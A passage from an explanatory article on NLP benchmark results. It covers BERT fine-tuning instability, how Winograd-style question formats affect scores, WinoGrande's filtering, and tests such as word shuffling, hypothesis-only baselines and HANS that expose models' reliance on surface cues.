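|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 71.1 |
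| MRPC, F1 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA, correlation × 100 | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 | 65.3 |

With the usual training recipe, models scored below the majority baseline of 53% on RTE on average. The new recipe raises the average by 16 points but the best run by less than 4. Most published BERT scores come from the best of several runs, so they already exclude the failed ones. A well-trained BERT still gets only about 70% on RTE, and failed runs cannot explain why it does so much worse than people.

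Training on fewer examples usually also means fewer updates, and Mosbach and colleagues separated the two effects. They cut MRPC, CoLA and QNLI to 1,000 examples each and trained BERT on them with 25 seeds. With three passes through the data, many more runs failed than on the full sets. When they trained for as many updates as on the full sets, no runs failed on MRPC or QNLI and one failed on CoLA. Few updates therefore make training unreliable, but the scores were still lower than with all the data, so having few examples also reduces accuracy.

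Zhang and colleagues also tried resetting the top few layers to random values before fine-tuning, because they suspected that these layers had become too specialized in predicting hidden words. This raised the average on RTE from 69.5% to 72.6%, while training for longer raised it to 72.3%. Doing both gave 73.1%, so the two remedies seem to fix much the same problem.

### Instability in newer experiments

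The correction has been standard for years, but training can still be unstable. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks, including both GLUE's and SuperGLUE's copies of RTE. The two copies have the same data, but average accuracy was 84.0% on GLUE's and 69.6% on SuperGLUE's, where the standard deviation between runs was 18.2 points. Zhou and colleagues don't list the individual runs, but the SuperGLUE figures are consistent with three runs at about 84% and two that gave every pair the same label. The training settings for the two copies may have differed, and if so, that difference changed the average by 14 points.

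Across the 13 tasks, Zhou and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.25) between training set size and spread. Two reading tasks with several thousand examples were also unstable, so instability isn't confined to the smallest sets.

They also compared the runs example by example, since two models with the same accuracy may get different examples right. On SST-2, two runs gave the same label 98% of the time. On MRPC, they report that two runs were both right on only 52% of the pairs, although the average accuracy was 90%. This must be a mistake, because two models that are each wrong on 10% of the pairs are both right on at least 80%.

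Much larger models have the same problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on reasoning in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Scores differed more between these runs than after any change to the data or the training recipe. Three runs is a small sample, and the paper notes that the model's design, in which each word passes through only part of the network, may increase the variation.

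### MNLI's benefit once training is stable

Phang and colleagues found that intermediate training also made BERT's runs less variable, mainly because fewer of them failed. It is therefore unclear whether BERT learns anything about entailment from MNLI or only gets through the unstable early stage of fine-tuning more reliably.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with the corrected Adam, which had already removed the failures. They chose their settings on half of each development set and averaged the scores of 20 runs on the other half. The MRPC scores appear to be F1.

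| Task | BERT alone | After MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 81.8 ± 1.7 |
| MRPC | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 91.8 ± 1.0 |
| CoLA | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 63.9 ± 1.8 |

Better training makes BERT reliable on RTE but leaves it about 20 points below the human score. Training on MNLI's labelled entailment examples still raises the average by 12 points, which closes more than half of that gap and is about four times the gain from resetting layers or training for longer. The other remedies that Zhang and colleagues tested, most of which keep the model's weights close to their pretrained values, helped little once the correction was in place.

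Adding MNLI to the training data raises the MRPC score by one point, which is no more than the usual difference between two runs. The score on CoLA, which does not test entailment, rises by almost as much.

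## Experiments that change the form of the Winograd question

Until May 2019, no system did better on WNLI than the majority baseline of 65.1%, or 95 of the 146 test rows. By July, the best system got 132 rows right. In their 2020 review, Kocijan and colleagues list T5 at 94.5%, or 138 rows, about level with the crowdworkers' 139 out of 145.

The designers of the systems that beat the baseline turned each row from an entailment problem back into a question about which noun a pronoun refers to. They also trained their systems on extra pronoun examples, and the best system replaced BERT with a model that had more pretraining. Researchers have since tried to separate the effects of these changes and to find out whether a model that solves the puzzles has any common sense.

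### Filling in a blank

The first to beat the baseline were Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. BERT learns to predict hidden words during pretraining, and they used this ability to choose between nouns. One WNLI row pairs "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" with "The trophy is too large". Their program handles it as follows:

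1. It finds the pronoun by comparing the two sentences, which shows that "the trophy" replaced "it".
2. It lists the other nouns in the premise as rival candidates. Here the only rival is the suitcase.
3. It hides the pronoun behind a mask, as in pretraining, which leaves "because ___ is too large". A candidate that BERT splits into several word pieces gets one mask for each piece.
4. BERT gives each candidate a probability of filling the blank. If a candidate has several pieces, the program averages the logarithms of their probabilities.
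5. The program answers "entailment" if the hypothesis's noun has the highest score and "not entailment" if another noun does.

Here BERT keeps its word-prediction layer from pretraining instead of getting a new classification layer, so it can answer without any training on pronouns.

Kocijan and colleagues also trained it further. If c₁ is the correct noun for a sentence s and c₂ is the wrong one, their loss is

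L = −log P(c₁|s) + α × max(0, log P(c₂|s) − log P(c₁|s) + β),

where P(c|s) is the probability that BERT gives to noun c in the blank. The first term falls as the correct noun becomes more probable. The second is a penalty that disappears once the correct noun is far enough ahead of the wrong one. They settled on α = 20 and β = 0.2, so the correct noun has to be about 1.22 times as probable as its rival.

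Suppose BERT gives the correct answer, "trophy", a probability of 0.3 and "suitcase" 0.2. "Trophy" is far enough ahead that there is no penalty, and the loss is 1.2. If both have a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 4 and the loss is 5.6. If "trophy" has 0.1 and "suitcase" 0.2, the loss is 20.2. Training therefore changes the model most on puzzles that it gets wrong or nearly gets wrong.

Kocijan and colleagues took their training examples from two sources. The first was a set of 1,886 pronoun puzzles that undergraduates had written a few years earlier under looser rules than Levesque's. The researchers trained on 1,322 of these, minus six that reappear in the Winograd collection. The second source was Wikipedia, where their program looked for sentences that use the same noun twice, hid the second use, and offered the other nouns in the sentence as wrong answers. This produced about 130 million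 examples, of which they kept 2.4 million at random.

In a sample of 200 of the Wikipedia examples checked by hand, 45% were hard, 45.5% easy, 8.5% unsolvable and 1% garbled. In one unsolvable example, the golfers Palmer and Crenshaw used the same model of putter, and the question is whose putter was nicknamed "Little Ben". The sentence does not give the answer, although a golf fan might know that Crenshaw's first name is Ben.

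They left out WNLI's own training set because some of its examples share a premise with the development set. The table shows the larger BERT's results on the WNLI test set and on the original collection of 273 Winograd questions, where guessing gets 50%.

| Extra training | Original collection | WNLI test | WNLI rows right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 65.8 | 96 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 61.9 | 71.2 | 104 |
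| Student puzzles | 71.4 | 71.9 | 105 |
| Wikipedia sentences, then student puzzles | 72.5 | 74.7 | 109 |

With the new form alone, BERT got one more row right than the majority baseline. That comparison understates BERT's ability, because the baseline answers "not entailment" every time, while BERT in the new form always accepts one of the nouns. If each pronoun had three candidates, picking one at random would get only about 55% of the rows right. BERT's 61.9% on the original collection is also above chance.

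Most of the improvement came from the 1,316 student puzzles, which led to nine more correct rows. The 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences added only four more, a difference that could easily be chance on such a small test. The student puzzles come in pairs that differ by a word, as Winograd schemas do, and the pairing may matter. When Kocijan and colleagues trained on half the student set, the model got 66.3% on the original collection if they kept one puzzle from each pair and 70.3% if they kept whole pairs.

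Ruan, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge*, tested BERT on the same choice using its other pretraining task, next sentence prediction. They wrote each noun into the sentence, split the sentence just before it, and used BERT to judge which second half was the better continuation. Without further training, the larger BERT scored 52.0% on the original collection, ten points below its fill-in-the-blank score. After training on the student puzzles, it scored 68.1%, and the gap narrowed to about three points.

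### From 75% to 90%

In June 2019 RoBERTa scored 89.0% on WNLI, using the fill-in-the-blank method with a loss that compares all the candidate nouns at once. In July, *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2019) also reported 89%, from a combination of several BERT-based models. Each model combines the fill-in-the-blank score with a second score for how similar BERT's vector for the pronoun is to its vector for each noun. T5 reads the sentence with the pronoun marked and writes out the noun that the pronoun refers to.

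In their 2020 review, Kocijan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over their own score of 74.7% to more pretraining and the use of WNLI's training set.

The WNLI test may also be easier than the original collection. He et al. got 89% on WNLI and 90.0% on 60 pronoun questions from published texts, but only 75.1% on the original Winograd questions. The 60 questions and some of WNLI's have no twins to rule out shortcuts.

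### Six forms of one question

Each of these systems changed the model, the training data and the form of the question at once. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) changed only the form. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the 554 training examples of SuperGLUE's version of the pronoun task, using six forms that move in small steps from SuperGLUE's yes-or-no question to the fill-in-the-blank method. For each form they ran 60 trials with randomly chosen learning rate, batch size, training length and seed. The test scores in the table come from combining the predictions of each form's five best runs.

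| What the model reads | How it trains | How it answers | Test accuracy | Standard deviation between runs (validation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the pronoun and one noun marked | Yes or no for the noun | Yes or no | 80 | 4 |
| Sentence with the noun in the pronoun's place | Yes or no for the noun | Yes or no | 67 | 5 |
| The same | Yes or no for the noun | Picks the highest-scoring noun | 86 | 6 |
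| The same, once for each noun | Yes or no for every noun together | Picks the highest-scoring noun | 77 | 8 |
| The same, once for each noun | Chooses among the nouns | Picks the highest-scoring noun | 77 | 7 |
| Sentence with a blank for the pronoun | Chooses among the nouns, using the word-prediction layer | Picks the highest-scoring noun | 86 | 2 |

Between the first form and the last, validation accuracy rose by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 points for BERT, or about 22 and 11 of the 104 validation examples. The blank also made training much more reliable for RoBERTa, probably because the model keeps a layer that is already trained, but it did not do so for BERT.

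The test scores show a smaller gain and do not quite match the paper's text. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy rises by 6% when a model trained on yes-or-no questions picks the best noun at the end instead of judging one noun alone. In their table, that step raises the score by 19 points, from 67 to 86. They may have compared the wrong pair of rows, since the marked-noun form scores 80, which is 6 points below the two forms that score 86.

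The rise from 80 to 86 on the test set is also much smaller than the 21.1 points on the validation set. Picking the five best of 60 runs hides how badly a typical run does, and this raises the scores of unreliable forms most. The test set has only 146 examples, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about three points. Liu and colleagues therefore rely on the spread of validation scores, which is better evidence of how a form affects a typical run.

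### How much of the difficulty was the form

There is strong evidence that the form of the question causes low scores. With the same pretrained weights and training examples, changing the form can raise a model's score by 20 points, enough to make a model that looked incapable look nearly human. Part of the gain comes from information that the yes-or-no form leaves out. A model that can compare all the candidates only has to rank them, because exactly one is right. SuperGLUE's data supply one noun per example, so Liu and colleagues used a separate program to find the others. They argue that this step raises scores without improving the model's reasoning, and that test designers should either supply the candidates or forbid their use.

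The second of the six forms is the closest to WNLI's sentence pairs, though none matches them. The model sees the noun in place of the pronoun and answers yes or no. RoBERTa scored 67% on this form, about three examples above the majority baseline. This suggests that a better pretrained model would also have struggled with WNLI as GLUE presented it.

The form of the question is only part of the explanation. RoBERTa beat BERT when both used the fill-in-the-blank form, and it gained twice as much from the change. The best RoBERTa runs also scored 80% in SuperGLUE's original form, where BERT had scored 64%. More pretraining can therefore make up for an awkward question, but improving the question does not fully make up for BERT's lack of pretraining. BERT's gain of only one row on WNLI before any pronoun training also supports this.

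The benefit of choosing among nouns may not carry over to other tests. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger WinoGrande collection and found that picking the best noun at the end did not help by itself. *Does the Objective Matter?* (Yordanov, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) compared four ways of training a model on pronoun puzzles. Ranking whole sentences worked best on puzzles like the training examples, although its results varied considerably with the random seed. Comparing the pronoun's vector with each noun's worked best on puzzles from other sources.

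### Word association and swapped names

Before BERT, Trinh and Le's *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018) replaced the pronoun with each candidate noun and chose the sentence to which language models gave the higher probability. Fourteen models together got 63.7% on the original collection, which Trinh and Le took as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge".

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, tested that claim in two ways. They separated out the 37 questions that word association can answer, and they found 131 sentences in which the two candidates can be swapped. In one of them, Emma didn't pass Janie the ball "although she saw that she was open". Swapping the names also swaps the correct answer, so a model that merely prefers "Emma" will get one version wrong. The last two rows of the table come from Kocijan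 and colleagues (2019), who ran the same tests on BERT.

| System | Association questions | Other questions | Names in original order | Names swapped | Answer changes with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's 14 models | 83.8 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 53.4 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 91.9 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| BERT, no pronoun training | 73.0 | 60.2 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 45.8 |
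| BERT, Wikipedia and student puzzles | 75.7 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 55.0 |

Trinh and Le's models did well when word association was enough to find the answer, but were close to chance once the names were swapped. Training on pronouns nearly closed BERT's gap between sentences where association was enough and those where it wasn't, and raised its accuracy on the swapped sentences to 71%. But BERT still gave the same answer after 45% of the swaps, which meant getting one version right and the other wrong. Together with its accuracy on each version, this implies that it got both right only about half of the time.

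### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that the original Winograd collection contained clues that people could not spot, so they built a larger collection, *WinoGrande*, designed to avoid them.

1. Crowdworkers wrote about 77,000 questions in twin pairs, using words from random how-to articles to keep the topics varied. Other workers checked each question, and 53,000 passed.
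2. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of these, set them aside, and used the model to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into a vector.
3. They trained 64 simple classifiers, each on 10,000 of the vectors chosen at random, and had them answer the remaining questions.
4. They removed up to 500 of the questions that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few such questions were left.

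The filter removed one pair in which William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is "weak" or "strong". A model can answer by matching the negative word to the person in the negative half of the sentence. The filter kept a pair in which Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has "less" or "more" time to get ready for school.

On the WinoGrande test set, people answered 94.0% of the questions correctly, RoBERTa 79.1% and BERT 64.9%. RoBERTa needed 40,938 training examples to reach that score. It got 67.6% with 2,558 examples and 50.4% with 160. The trained RoBERTa model then scored 90.1% on the original Winograd Schema Challenge without any further training. Sakaguchi and colleagues suggested that the model may have learned some common sense that carries over, or that the older tests may share accidental patterns with the training data.

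The training data give some support to the second explanation. The 40,938 examples include about 31,000 that the filter had removed as too easy. RoBERTa did no better than chance when trained only on the 9,248 examples that passed the filter, but it reached 74.7% when trained on a similar number of unfiltered ones. However, the filter used RoBERTa's own vectors, so it removed the questions that RoBERTa could most easily learn from, and some of these may be sound.

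WinoGrande has flaws of its own. In their 2022 history, Kocijan and colleagues count 56% of the filtered questions as having no twin, whereas Sakaguchi and colleagues had reported a third. Some questions give away the answer, such as one about a waiter who cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths "because the ___ were square". By 2021 a system based on T5 had reached 91.3% on WinoGrande. Among models shown at most a few examples, *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2. Both models are now more than two years old.

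### Scoring the twins together

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, gave a model credit only if it answered both twins correctly, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Under this scoring, the score of a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande fell from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original collection and from 71.5% to 58.5% on the WinoGrande pairs.

On the original collection, the model got 28 of 272 questions wrong and failed 28 of 136 pairs, so every error was in a different pair. In each of those pairs it picked the same noun for both twins, as if the special word made no difference. But it got both twins right in about four-fifths of the pairs, so its answer usually depended on that word.

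Elazar and colleagues also removed the information a person would need to answer the questions. In one test they deleted both candidate nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part of the sentence with the pronoun. RoBERTa still got 60.7% and 64.9% of the original questions right, which suggests that some of those questions contain clues a person would not use. On WinoGrande it got about 53% in both tests.

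In their last test, Elazar and colleagues did not train the models on pronouns. They put the correct noun in the pronoun's place, hid the special word, and had the model choose between two words, such as "large" and "small". RoBERTa-large got both twins right in 47.8% of the original pairs, and the largest ALBERT, another descendant of BERT, did so in 57.6%. On WinoGrande, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers trusted the WinoGrande result more and concluded that pretrained models have little common sense before fine-tuning.

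That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. RoBERTa's scores on WinoGrande imply that it chose the same word for both twins in about 85% of the pairs, so a general preference for the more common word probably hid any information it had about the situation. Elazar and colleagues mention unnatural sentences in WinoGrande as another possible cause, such as one that contrasts a "steel property" with a "wooden property".

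### Puzzles that resemble the training text

A model could also do well on the puzzles because it has read them, or sentences very like them. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched the models' training text for sentences that contain a puzzle's two main phrases, in order and within ten words of each other. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", they found sentences about someone who could not lift a heavy box, and the puzzle itself.

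BERT got 79.2% of the original questions right when the search found a similar sentence in its training data and 69.5% when it did not. RoBERTa got 91.7% and 85.7%, but the second figure covers only 21 of the 273 questions. Emami and colleagues had fine-tuned RoBERTa on WNLI's training set, which repeats much of the original collection, and their search included that set. RoBERTa's 91.2% on the original collection was therefore measured partly on questions it had been trained on.

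The WNLI test set does not have this problem, because its examples were unpublished. Some of the novels they come from may have been in the models' pretraining text, but a copy of a passage has the same ambiguous pronoun as the test example. Emami and colleagues similarly note that exact copies of Winograd sentences do not reveal the answer. A similar sentence with an unambiguous pronoun would help a model more.

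They also warn that the matched questions may simply be easier. Both models still did much better than chance on the unmatched questions in the original collection and the student puzzles. Emami and colleagues then collected 64,301 new pronoun problems from Reddit, which the models' pretraining text did not use directly. RoBERTa got 76.6% of the test problems right and did almost equally well on matched and unmatched ones. Similar training sentences can explain some of the high scores, but not most of RoBERTa's advantage over guessing.

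### The verdict of the challenge's authors

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who wrote the 2012 proposal with Levesque, wrote the 2022 history with Kocijan and colleagues. They accept that language models have beaten the challenge and conclude that it failed as a test of commonsense reasoning. It was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but a program can solve it without the abilities people use.

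The Winograd challenge's designers had assumed that because people need knowledge about trophies and suitcases to understand the pronoun, a program would need it too. But a model trained on pronoun puzzles may be able to use the fact that small things fit into large ones only to choose nouns, and not to plan how to pack a box. The designers think the challenge may have been beaten sooner because it did not require programs to explain their answers, though they add that explanations would have been hard to mark. Several groups later built sets of correct and incorrect explanations for the puzzles, and models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation.

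The researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern in 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan was a graduate student when his system became the first to beat WNLI's baseline.

Their argument shows that passing the test does not prove common sense, but not that the models that passed had none. The mistakes they cite come mostly from GPT-3 and other systems of its time, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. They also note that Elazar and colleagues focused on models trained on labelled examples, and that this analysis does not cover the more recent successes of models without such training.

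If a model can solve the puzzles by finding patterns in words, then neither BERT's failure on WNLI in 2018 nor RoBERTa's success proves whether the model had common sense. Lack of knowledge was clearly the obstacle for one older kind of system. A logic program that Kocijan and colleagues describe in their 2020 review solved 240 of 285 Winograd questions when a person supplied the background facts and the analysis of each sentence. It solved 120 when it had to find both itself.

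## Tests that alter the input sentences

Some GLUE tasks may be easier than others because models can solve them with surface cues. A surface cue is a feature, such as a telling word or a large overlap between two sentences, that predicts the label without any understanding of the sentence. To look for such cues, researchers scramble the words, hide one of the two sentences, or write new pairs in which the cue points to the wrong label. The results fit this explanation well for sentiment and fairly well for question matching. RTE depends more on word order than those tasks, although models also get many RTE pairs wrong by relying on word overlap. MRPC does not fit the explanation, because models need word order no more for it than for the film reviews in the sentiment task, yet they do worse on it.

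### Shuffling the words of one sentence

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on seven GLUE tasks and then scrambled the sentences they tested them on. They left out WNLI because models did little better on it than guessing, and MNLI because it has three labels. For the six tasks with two labels, the experiment went as follows:

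1. They took the development set and kept only the examples that the model had labelled correctly. The sentence to be scrambled also had to have more than three words.
2. They removed random examples from the larger class until both labels were equally common.
3. They put the words of one sentence in random order and left the rest of the input alone. In RTE this was the hypothesis, in QNLI the question, and in MRPC and QQP the first sentence of the pair.
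4. They counted how many answers were still correct, repeated this with ten random shuffles, and averaged over the three models.

Accuracy before the shuffle is 100%, since only correct answers got in. A model that noticed the nonsense would presumably choose the negative label ("not entailment", "not equivalent", "unacceptable") every time. That label is right for half of the examples, so its accuracy would fall to 50%. Pham and colleagues turn the fall into a sensitivity score,

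s = (100 − p) / (100 − b),

where p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is the score for guessing. On RTE, p is 75.69 and b is 50, so s = 24.31 / 50 = 0.49. A score of 0 means that shuffling changed nothing, and 1 means that it brought the model down to guessing. If every changed answer was a "yes" that became a "no", s is also the share of the "yes" pairs that changed, which for RTE is about half.

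The table adds a gentler test, in which Pham and colleagues moved three-word chunks around, and one in which they only swapped two random nouns. The example counts are for RoBERTa.

| Task | Examples | Still correct, words shuffled | Sensitivity, words shuffled | Sensitivity, three-word chunks shuffled | Still correct, two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 308 | 50.7% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 71.8% |
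| RTE | 144 | 75.7% | 0.49 | 0.30 | 85.9% |
| QQP | 25,366 | 83.2% | 0.34 | 0.22 | 86.9% |
| MRPC | 202 | 83.9% | 0.32 | 0.21 | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | 804 | 84.0% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 97.8% |
| QNLI | 5,000 | 89.4% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 94.3% |

The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, so its near-perfect score for sensitivity to word order mainly confirms that the method works. Of the other five tasks, RTE depends most on word order. MRPC and SST-2 are equally sensitive to it.

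The noun swap should be the more demanding test, because the sentence usually stays grammatical while its meaning changes. In one QNLI question, the swap changed Phillips managing the Apollo missions to Apollo managing the Phillips missions, and RoBERTa was still 99% sure that the accompanying sentence contained the answer. Swapping two nouns rarely turns a good review into a bad one, so the 97.8% on SST-2 is not a flaw. The 96.5% on MRPC is much harder to excuse, because the task is to judge whether two sentences report the same facts.

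In STS-B, sentence pairs are rated for similarity on a scale, so Pham and colleagues compared Spearman correlations instead of accuracy. Shuffling one sentence of each pair lowered the correlation from 89.67 to 87.80. The models gave the shuffled pairs nearly the same spread of similarity scores as the original pairs.

### What the models use instead

For SST-2, a single word is often enough to predict the label. Pham and colleagues took the 523 reviews that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five random shuffles. They found the most important word in each review with LIME, a program that hides words at random and records how the model's confidence changes. They then looked the word up in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When the word was positive, the review was positive in all 174 cases. When it was negative, the review was negative in 119 of 126 cases.

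From this they estimate that one word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the reviews in the SST-2 development set. But the dictionary contained only 300 of the 523 words, so the estimate seems to assume that the missing words are equally reliable. The words they did find predict the labels of 293 of the set's 872 reviews, about a third, which is still a large share.

On tasks with two sentences, the models match words between them. A network like RoBERTa contains 144 attention heads, components that each determine how much one word draws on another. Pham and colleagues found 15 heads in the QNLI model that link similar words in the question and the candidate answer ("manage" and "managed"), whatever the word order. Switching off these 15 heads cut accuracy on previously correct examples from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%. GLUE's designers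 built QNLI so that the sentence with the closest wording would often be the wrong one, but the models evidently still benefit a good deal from matching words.

Three of these heads do most of the matching on the other pair tasks too, 89% on RTE and 83% on MRPC. So RTE models also match words, but matching alone works less well for them than for the other models.

### How far the shuffling results can be trusted

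The gap between RTE and the other tasks is uncertain because the samples are small, with about 144 examples per model for RTE and about 202 for MRPC. By the usual formula, the eight-point difference between these two tasks is a little under two standard errors for a single model. Shuffling the same few sentences ten times does not reduce this uncertainty much. In a separate run with RoBERTa alone, the RTE and MRPC sensitivities were nearly the same, at 0.38 and 0.32. The gap reappears in the larger RoBERTa model, with sensitivities of 0.52 on RTE, 0.29 on MRPC and 0.33 on SST-2.

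RTE's high score may also reflect the models' lower confidence in their answers to the unaltered sentences. Their average confidence was 0.81 on RTE, 0.91 on MRPC and 0.99 on SST-2, and the smaller BERT got only 64% of the RTE development set right. Some of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and almost any change to the input can flip a guess. Low confidence probably explains part of the score, but it cannot explain all of it, because the larger RoBERTa gets 81% of RTE right and is slightly more sensitive to word order than the smaller models.

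The experiment also tested only pairs that the models had answered correctly, but word order may matter most on the pairs they got wrong.

An unchanged answer on scrambled text does not prove that a model ignores word order in normal text. None of the models had seen scrambled sentences in fine-tuning, and none could answer that the input made no sense. One RTE hypothesis, that about 33.5 million people live in Tokyo, began "people in million 33.5 live Tokyo" after a shuffle. RoBERTa still answered "entailment", though its confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.79. A person forced to choose would probably give the same answer. Pham and colleagues cite studies in which people read scrambled sentences much as they read normal ones, particularly when only one meaning is plausible.

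If making a model more sensitive to word order improved its score on a task, that would be better evidence that the task requires word order. Pham and colleagues therefore trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, then trained it on each GLUE task. Its sensitivity to word order rose from 0.38 to 0.72 on RTE and from 0.32 to 0.54 on MRPC. Its average accuracy rose by 1.0 point on RTE and 0.06 on MRPC, and fell by 0.3 on SST-2. RTE gained most, as expected, but one point is three pairs out of 277, and repeated runs with the same training setup can differ by far more on RTE. When other researchers trained BERT on a scrambled-sentence task before RTE, its RTE score fell by ten points.

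The internal representations of current large models clearly reflect word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly two models arrange the same sentences in their internal representations. When one model is given a paraphrase of each sentence, the similarity falls only from 0.47 to 0.44. When it is given the same words scrambled, the similarity falls to 0.22, about as low as for a plain list of words. Scrambling makes almost no difference in the first layer, and its effect grows through the middle of the network. These similarities don't measure task performance, and a model can represent word order without using it to choose a label.

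### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

An entailment question has two sentences, and a model should need both to answer it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses from two large entailment datasets, SNLI and MNLI. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the two MNLI test sets, against baselines of about 35%.

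The cues come from the way people wrote the hypotheses. A crowdworker saw a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many workers fell into habits:

- To contradict a premise, they added "no", "never" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with nearly any activity.
- For a sentence that follows, they made the premise vaguer, so that a dog became an animal and a beach became "outdoors".
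- For a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, such as that a woman was selling bamboo sticks to support her family. These sentences also tended to be longer.

Some of this probably came from the instructions to SNLI's workers, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample answer for a premise about two dogs in a field.

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three pre-BERT entailment models scored 87.6% on the easy part of MNLI's first test set and 64.1% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on these cues. But 64.1% is nearly twice what guessing would give, so the models had learned something from the premise too. The cues also matter less for BERT's score than for the earlier models'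 scores. The hypothesis-only classifier gets 29% of the way from the MNLI baseline to a perfect score, and BERT gets 80% of the way.

Removing the easy examples would not solve the problem. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in the other two classes, where it would become a cue for those. The easy examples are also correct, and they teach facts a model needs, such as that a dog is an animal.

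Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), and their hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six. One of the other four is relevant to WNLI because it also consists of pronoun puzzles converted into entailment pairs. Undergraduates wrote the puzzles, and later systems trained on them. The model scored 49.95% on this dataset, exactly the majority baseline. Each puzzle has a twin that differs by a word, which leaves little in the hypothesis to exploit, although tests that delete part of the sentence have found some association effects in the original Winograd collection.

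Neither group tested GLUE's RTE. RTE's annotators did not have to write three hypotheses for every premise, so the same habits should be rarer. In the GLUE paper, the networks trained on RTE alone barely beat chance, even when given both sentences. If RTE's hypotheses contain cues, 2,490 training examples were too few for those networks to learn them.

Word overlap does help on RTE, however, by amounts that vary from year to year. Poliak and colleagues quote a 2009 study in which MacCartney tested the early challenges with a simple model that ignores word order. The first challenge's test was the hardest for the model, the second's was about 4% easier and the third's about 9% easier. The annotators of the first challenge had tried to stop overlap from giving away the answer.

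Researchers still use hypothesis-only tests to check new data. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) introduces Hebrew entailment pairs made from existing Hebrew material. Two hypothesis-only classifiers score 0.407 and 0.424 on these pairs, and 0.470 and 0.578 on an older Hebrew set translated from English. For SNLI, the paper gives a hypothesis-only score of 0.72 from a 2025 study, which is higher than in 2018 because a stronger classifier finds more clues to the labels in the same sentences.

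Another approach is to have people write examples that current models get wrong, as *Adversarial NLI* (2019) did in three rounds. RoBERTa trained only on this data scored 43.3% in the second round and 43.0% in the third, compared with 42.6% and 41.5% when it saw only the hypotheses. The hypotheses alone therefore revealed little about the labels, and adding the premises barely helped. Pham and colleagues shuffled the words in this set too and found a sensitivity of 0.63, higher than for any GLUE task except CoLA. That fits the idea that entailment is harder when surface cues are scarce, but these models were close to guessing, so low confidence may again explain some of the sensitivity.

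### Entailment by word overlap

A model that sees both sentences can still take a shortcut, by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all of the hypothesis's words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to catch models doing this. It covers three versions of the shortcut:

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT, when the hypothesis follows | BERT, when it does not |
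|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Accept any complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

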